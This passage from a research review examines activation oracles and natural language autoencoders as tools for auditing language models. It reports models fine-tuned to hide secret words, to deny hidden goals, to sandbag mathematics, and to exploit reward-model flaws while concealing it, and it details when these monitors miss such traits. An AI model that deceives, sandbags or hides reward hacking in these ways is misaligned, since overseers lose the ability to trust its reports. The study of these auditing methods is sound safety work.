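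Swapping the activations while keeping the question and the visible tokens fixed tests whether the oracle uses its input. If the answer stays the same, the activations had little influence on it. If the answer changes, the oracle may still have recovered earlier text from the new activations, as the edited reasoning about 17 × 23 shows. Removing the activations, as Jakkli and colleagues did for the censored topics, shows what the oracle produces from its own knowledge.

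### Oracles trained on the model that holds the secret

In the original experiments, the oracle was trained on a model without the secret and then read a model with it. An auditor may have only the suspicious model to train the oracle on. Two groups tested this arrangement in 2026 and found that the oracle often misses the trait that its training model has.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained oracles on activations from each copy. The table shows results for models that give hints and were fine-tuned only on the word game.

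| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word recovered | Word or a close association |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

Every oracle did worse on models that refuse to discuss the word, and the differences were smaller for these models. When one model had two secret words, an oracle trained on "leaf" activations missed "leaf" but could still find "moon", so the loss is specific to one word.

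Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same pattern with secret words in Gemma-2-9B and with two traits in a smaller model, a preference for Italian food and a fixation on military submarines. The oracle trained on the Italian-food model rarely detected that preference in related models but did detect the submarine fixation. The oracle trained on the submarine model detected the food preference but rarely the fixation.

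Their explanation starts by splitting each activation into two parts:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation of the model that the oracle trains on, and $\delta(x)$ depends on the prompt. The correct training answers depend on the prompt and never on $\mu$, so the oracle learns to ignore $\mu$. If the training model has a constant preference for Italian food, that preference becomes part of $\mu$. An oracle trained on the original model did not encounter this component in training and is more likely to report it. Fornasiere and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, not a proof.

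The oracle may instead inherit the secrecy, because it starts as a copy of a model that learned to keep the secret. That could apply to Fornasiere and colleagues' oracles, but it fits Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment poorly, because they describe every oracle as an adapter on the original Qwen3-8B and say that only the source of the training activations changed. They also found that a probe could still identify the secret word inside the failing oracle, and that removing the adapter from layers 18 to 23 partly restored the answer. The information seems to reach the oracle but not its output, although the probe may have identified the fine-tuned model rather than the word.

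Given these results, the successes on fine-tuned models show only that an oracle can report how a model differs from the one the oracle was trained on, which is easier than reporting whatever the model represents. The pirate steering result fits this interpretation, since a steering vector is also an addition that the oracle never saw in training. Fornasiere and colleagues also found that no oracle, including the one trained on the original model, recovered any secret word when the activations came from unrelated prompts.

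Even when an oracle is trained on a clean model, its performance varies between targets. *Telling FIBS* (2026) applied an oracle trained on the original model to eight fine-tuned models that deny having a hidden goal. The oracle separated lies from honest answers with an AUC between 0.80 and 1.00. But with the threshold set to flag 2% of honest answers, it detected only 6% of the lies from a model that deliberately underperforms at mathematics, and between 13% and 99% for the other seven.

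An auditor could train the oracle on an earlier version of the suspicious model. Fornasiere and colleagues leave open whether this works when a trait develops gradually. If the trait emerged while the model was first learning from web text, there may be no usable earlier version without it.

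## Whether natural language autoencoders describe a state or identify its input

Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know, but nobody knows the answer to most questions about what a model represents. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need such answers. One model describes an activation in words, another tries to rebuild the activation from those words, and both train to make the rebuilt vector match the original. A close match shows that the words contained enough information to identify the activation, but not that they describe what the model represented, since text that repeats or hints at the input might work just as well.

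### Training a verbalizer and a reconstructor together

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models and for several open ones. Each NLA has two parts:

- **The verbalizer (AV)** is a copy of the target model. It receives an activation $h$ in place of one token's vector and writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
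- **The reconstructor (AR)** is a copy of the target's first $\ell$ layers, where $\ell$ is the layer that $h$ came from. It reads $z$ and converts its own state at the last token into an estimate of $h$.

The researchers scale every activation to length 1 and train both parts to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\|h - AR(z)\|^2\right].$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because its output is discrete words, which gradients can't pass through. It writes several explanations of each activation and becomes more likely to produce the ones with the lowest reconstruction error.

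The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Untrained copies of the target write nonsense when given an activation, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets, each cut off at a random point, and listed the features a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from the summary. This gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4, and training the two together raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty on changes to the verbalizer's style keeps the text readable.

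The explanations sound like accounts of a model's processing partly because Claude, which had seen only the text, wrote the first examples that way.

### Two descriptions with the same score

If an explanation quotes the input, the reconstructor processes much the same words as the target model did. Because the reconstructor is a copy of the target's early layers, it can recompute a similar state from those words.

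Suppose a user writes "my teecher wants 2 pages on volcanos by tomorow can u do it", and the activation $h = (0.6, 0.8)$ has only two entries, one for the subject of the message and one for how young the writer seems. The vectors in the table are invented.

| Explanation | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A message reading "my teecher wants 2 pages on volcanos by tomorow" | (0.800, 0.600) | 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 |
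| The user is probably a child who wants homework done | (0.352, 0.936) | 0.248² + 0.136² = 0.08 |

The quotation doesn't mention age, but the reconstructor infers a young writer from the spelling, as the target did. Training rewards the two explanations equally. If every activation had this error and the activations averaged to zero, either style would have an FVE of 0.92. A researcher who already has the message learns nothing from the quotation, but the other explanation suggests what the target inferred.

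The second explanation isn't conclusive either. The verbalizer may have recovered part of the message and inferred the writer's age itself. Chalnev's *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, an interim report on a similar, independently developed method, raises both problems and concludes that the objective rewards guessing the context.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general objection that a text can contain enough information to recreate an activation, and so pass the reconstruction test, yet still be wrong about what the activation does in the model.

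Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this risk input inversion. Their explanations sometimes quote sentences from the input word for word, though quotation doesn't dominate. They argue that full inversion is impossible because the activations came from contexts longer than the 500-token limit on explanations. But the verbalizer may only need to quote the few sentences that affect the activation most, which the limit doesn't prevent. They accept that stronger optimisation could make the problem worse.

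### Identifying an activation takes little information

Chalnev's method pairs a decoder, which describes an activation in text, with an encoder, which turns the description back into a vector. Chalnev trained the pair on middle-layer activations from Qwen3-8B, then tested whether each description was specific enough to identify its activation. Chalnev ran 1,000 activations through both, and 95.7% of the resulting vectors were closer to their own original than to any of the other 999.

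Picking one item out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, while the decoder's 128 tokens of English can hold several hundred. A description can therefore be mostly wrong and still identify its activation. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the decoder described Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev treats the retrieval result as a check that the round trip works, not as evidence that the descriptions are good.

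In a second test, GPT-5 used the decoder's description of each text's last activation to answer yes-or-no questions about the text. Chalnev compared GPT-5's accuracy with that of a linear probe on the same activation.

| Question | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Is a biography's subject male or female? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Is the news story about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
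| Is the text in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Which language is it? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The probes had an advantage because Chalnev trained one for each question, while a single kind of description had to answer all six. Training the decoder on multilingual text raised the language score to 78.5%. The comparison shows that the descriptions leave out information that is easy to read from the activation, but not that the decoder was only reconstructing the input.

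The loss is clearer in arithmetic. Chalnev took the activation just after the equals sign in expressions such as "4 * 7 =". When the answer had two digits, the decoder never gave it correctly, but a probe on the same activation always found the first digit. The decoder seems to have recovered neither the answer nor the expression, because a model given the expression could have worked out the product.

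### Telling a true explanation from a false one

An overseer who reads an explanation already knows which activation it describes and needs to know whether its claims are true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports very different results for matching explanations to activations and for checking whether their claims are true. The experiment used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from 40 chat conversations. The reconstructor served as the judge, converting each candidate explanation into a vector and choosing the one closest to the real activation.

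The verbalizer's explanation of a conversation beat explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Another model then changed a single claim in each explanation, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright" for a conversation about trademark compliance. Across 35 conversations, the original beat these altered versions only 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47% to 73%), where chance is 50%.

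The reconstructor's error was more sensitive to rewording than to a false claim. It grew by an average of 0.06 degrees when one claim became false, by 1.78 degrees when the explanation was lightly reworded without changing its meaning, and by about 24 degrees when the explanation belonged to another conversation.

Denamganaï's 60.2% may understate the reconstructor's ability, because the test assumes that the verbalizer's original explanation is true, and verbalizers often get details wrong. If the original claim was already false, replacing it with another false claim gives the reconstructor little basis for favoring the original, which pushes the result towards 50%. However, the judge could compare each explanation with the real activation, an advantage no human overseer has.

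In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took 1,517 specific claims from the explanations of a released NLA for the same model, replaced each with a false alternative, and measured how much the reconstruction got worse. Reconstruction from the original explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only 2.1% of the replacements lowered the score by more than 0.05. The score held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist of the explanation.

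The 2.1% is a lower bound. In a control, a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the claim test missed specific facts at the same rate, the true share would be 7% or 8%, which is still small. A true claim can also have no effect on the score, for instance if the rest of the explanation implies it.

Dingeto attributes the result to the activation, which seems to hold few of the specific facts. Linear probes recovered those facts about a third as well as they recovered the gist, but the activation may still hold facts that a linear probe misses.

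Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar pattern with Claude Opus 4.6, where claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about named people or quotations. One explanation of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify any single claim. They advise reading explanations for themes and trusting details only if they recur at several nearby tokens.

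### Different secrets behind the same text

The best evidence that NLAs describe more than the input comes from models with secret words. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* used twelve such models, made by fine-tuning each of four open models to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". The verbalizers released for the original four models, without further training, named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

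Four of the prompts ask for the secret without containing any of the three words, so the three models built from one original received identical text. On these prompts, the verbalizer output the model's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time. Only the target model's weights differed, so the word must have reached the verbalizer through the activation.

This doesn't contradict the results of Denamganaï and Dingeto, because they tested claims about the input. Denamganaï argues that reading activations along with the transcript can outperform reading the transcript alone only on claims the transcript doesn't settle, such as what a secret word is. A verbalizer can report the word correctly and still confuse a trademark with a copyright.

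The limits on the activation-oracle results apply here too. The word may be only a constant trace of fine-tuning, and the verbalizers learned from models without the secret.

### What a model knows but doesn't report

A text can also contain information that the model cannot report when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, which shares one author with the original Anthropic paper, tested this with three attributes: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. Qwen3-8B predicted each attribute from the text, and then from the NLA's explanations of four to eight activations taken at random positions in the text. It was more accurate with the explanations for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question.

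These explanations gave Qwen information that it couldn't get by reading the text and answering. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so a better reader could find the information there. The result is evidence of privileged information only if "privileged" means unavailable from prompting the same model. It doesn't meet the stricter standard that the secret words meet.

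The verbalizer may also have learned to describe such attributes during training. The warm start uses summaries that a stronger model wrote, and these often mention genre and style. A text-trained baseline, like the one Bauer and colleagues tried for activation oracles, would test this.

### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help find out why a model misbehaves. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained on fabricated documents about flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training. The documents listed 52 supposed preferences, such as for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so.

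An automated auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting these flaws. With an NLA, the auditor could succeed without searching the model's training data, something earlier tools had not reliably made possible. It typically got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found NLA explanations that described this as a known bias of reward models. The NLA's training text didn't include the fabricated documents.

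But the verbalizer started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it could have written about reward models from its memory of those documents. The secret-word experiment avoids this problem because its verbalizers had never learned the secret. One result suggests that the activation mattered too. NLAs for a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models, although a verbalizer with the same memory should have been able to mention reward models at any layer.

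The source of the clue matters little if an auditor only wants to discover the hidden motive, but it matters if the auditor wants to claim that the model was thinking about reward models while it wrote the recipe.

The NLA added nothing when the auditor could search only the early training text, where the fabricated documents were, because searching was enough. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found.

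In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the model switched language, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The explanations were useful because they suggested a cause that the researchers could check in another way.

### Editing an explanation to change behaviour

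Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing an explanation could change the model's output. Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" instead.

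In a second test, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward. The model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation produced a vector that made odd answers more common. The edited words don't name the answer, so this is better evidence than the rhyme that the vector affected something before the model chose its output. The researchers note that the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

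Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading in which the vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The state affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

The interventions also test the reconstructor more than the verbalizer. A researcher could write both versions of a description by hand, run them through the reconstructor and perhaps steer the model just as well. Successful steering would then show that the reconstructor can turn words into effective vectors, but not that the verbalizer's description was accurate.

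The same difficulty affects the claim that NLAs detect when a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never voiced such a suspicion. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate of flagged transcripts.

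Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that encodes artificial wording or a benchmark's format would change in the same way. The verbalizer could recognise a test question from such cues even if the target model had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely than when the model is asked a follow-up question, because the verbalizer receives one activation instead of the whole transcript. This makes it harder to combine clues, but a single activation can still hold enough of the input for the verbalizer to recognise a benchmark.

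### Where the findings conflict

The sharpest disagreement is over whether better reconstruction means better explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that scores on their five evaluations rose with reconstruction quality, measured by FVE, in all three Claude models. Some gains were slight, such as Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on one evaluation. They acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five, so rising scores could partly reflect better recovery of the input.

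In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, every score rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, but some then fell even as reconstruction kept improving. The explanations became less informative about a book's period and the methods the model might be using to solve mathematics problems. They kept getting better at revealing secret words and describing steering vectors that the researchers had added. The study suggests that training for reconstruction may replace useful information in the explanations with information that helps reconstruction more.

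The two studies used different models and tests, so it is unclear how much they disagree. But the later study gives clear cases in which FVE rises while explanations become less useful to auditors, so FVE is a poor guide to when training should stop.

A second apparent conflict concerns private codes, wording that the verbalizer and reconstructor use differently from how a human reader would interpret it. For instance, a pair could use "blue" to signal a high price. Dingeto found such codes in all five runs of standard training on small synthetic texts whose true content was known. When a separately trained reconstructor replaced the original, the share of these false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

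Released NLAs show little sign of such codes. In Denamganaï's test, rewording an explanation with an outside model typically moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards another conversation's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found only small drops in FVE after paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French. The results are compatible because the objective permits codes but does not require them. In some of Anthropic's early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while FVE rose, so the warm start is probably a large part of why explanations stay in ordinary English.

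Two remedies have been tried for false claims, and both rely on more than reconstruction. One adds a language model that rewards claims it can verify against the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* found that this made the explanations more accurate, but applying it throughout training made them vague, so the researchers used it only for the last 50 rounds. The language model can't check claims about the autoencoded model's own processing, because the text doesn't contain the evidence needed to verify them.

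Dingeto trains the target model so that chosen facts stay readable by a linear probe, then checks explanations against the probe. On Pythia-160M, a small open model, the probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without this training. The check works only for facts the developer chose in advance, whereas much of the appeal of natural language autoencoders is that they need no questions.
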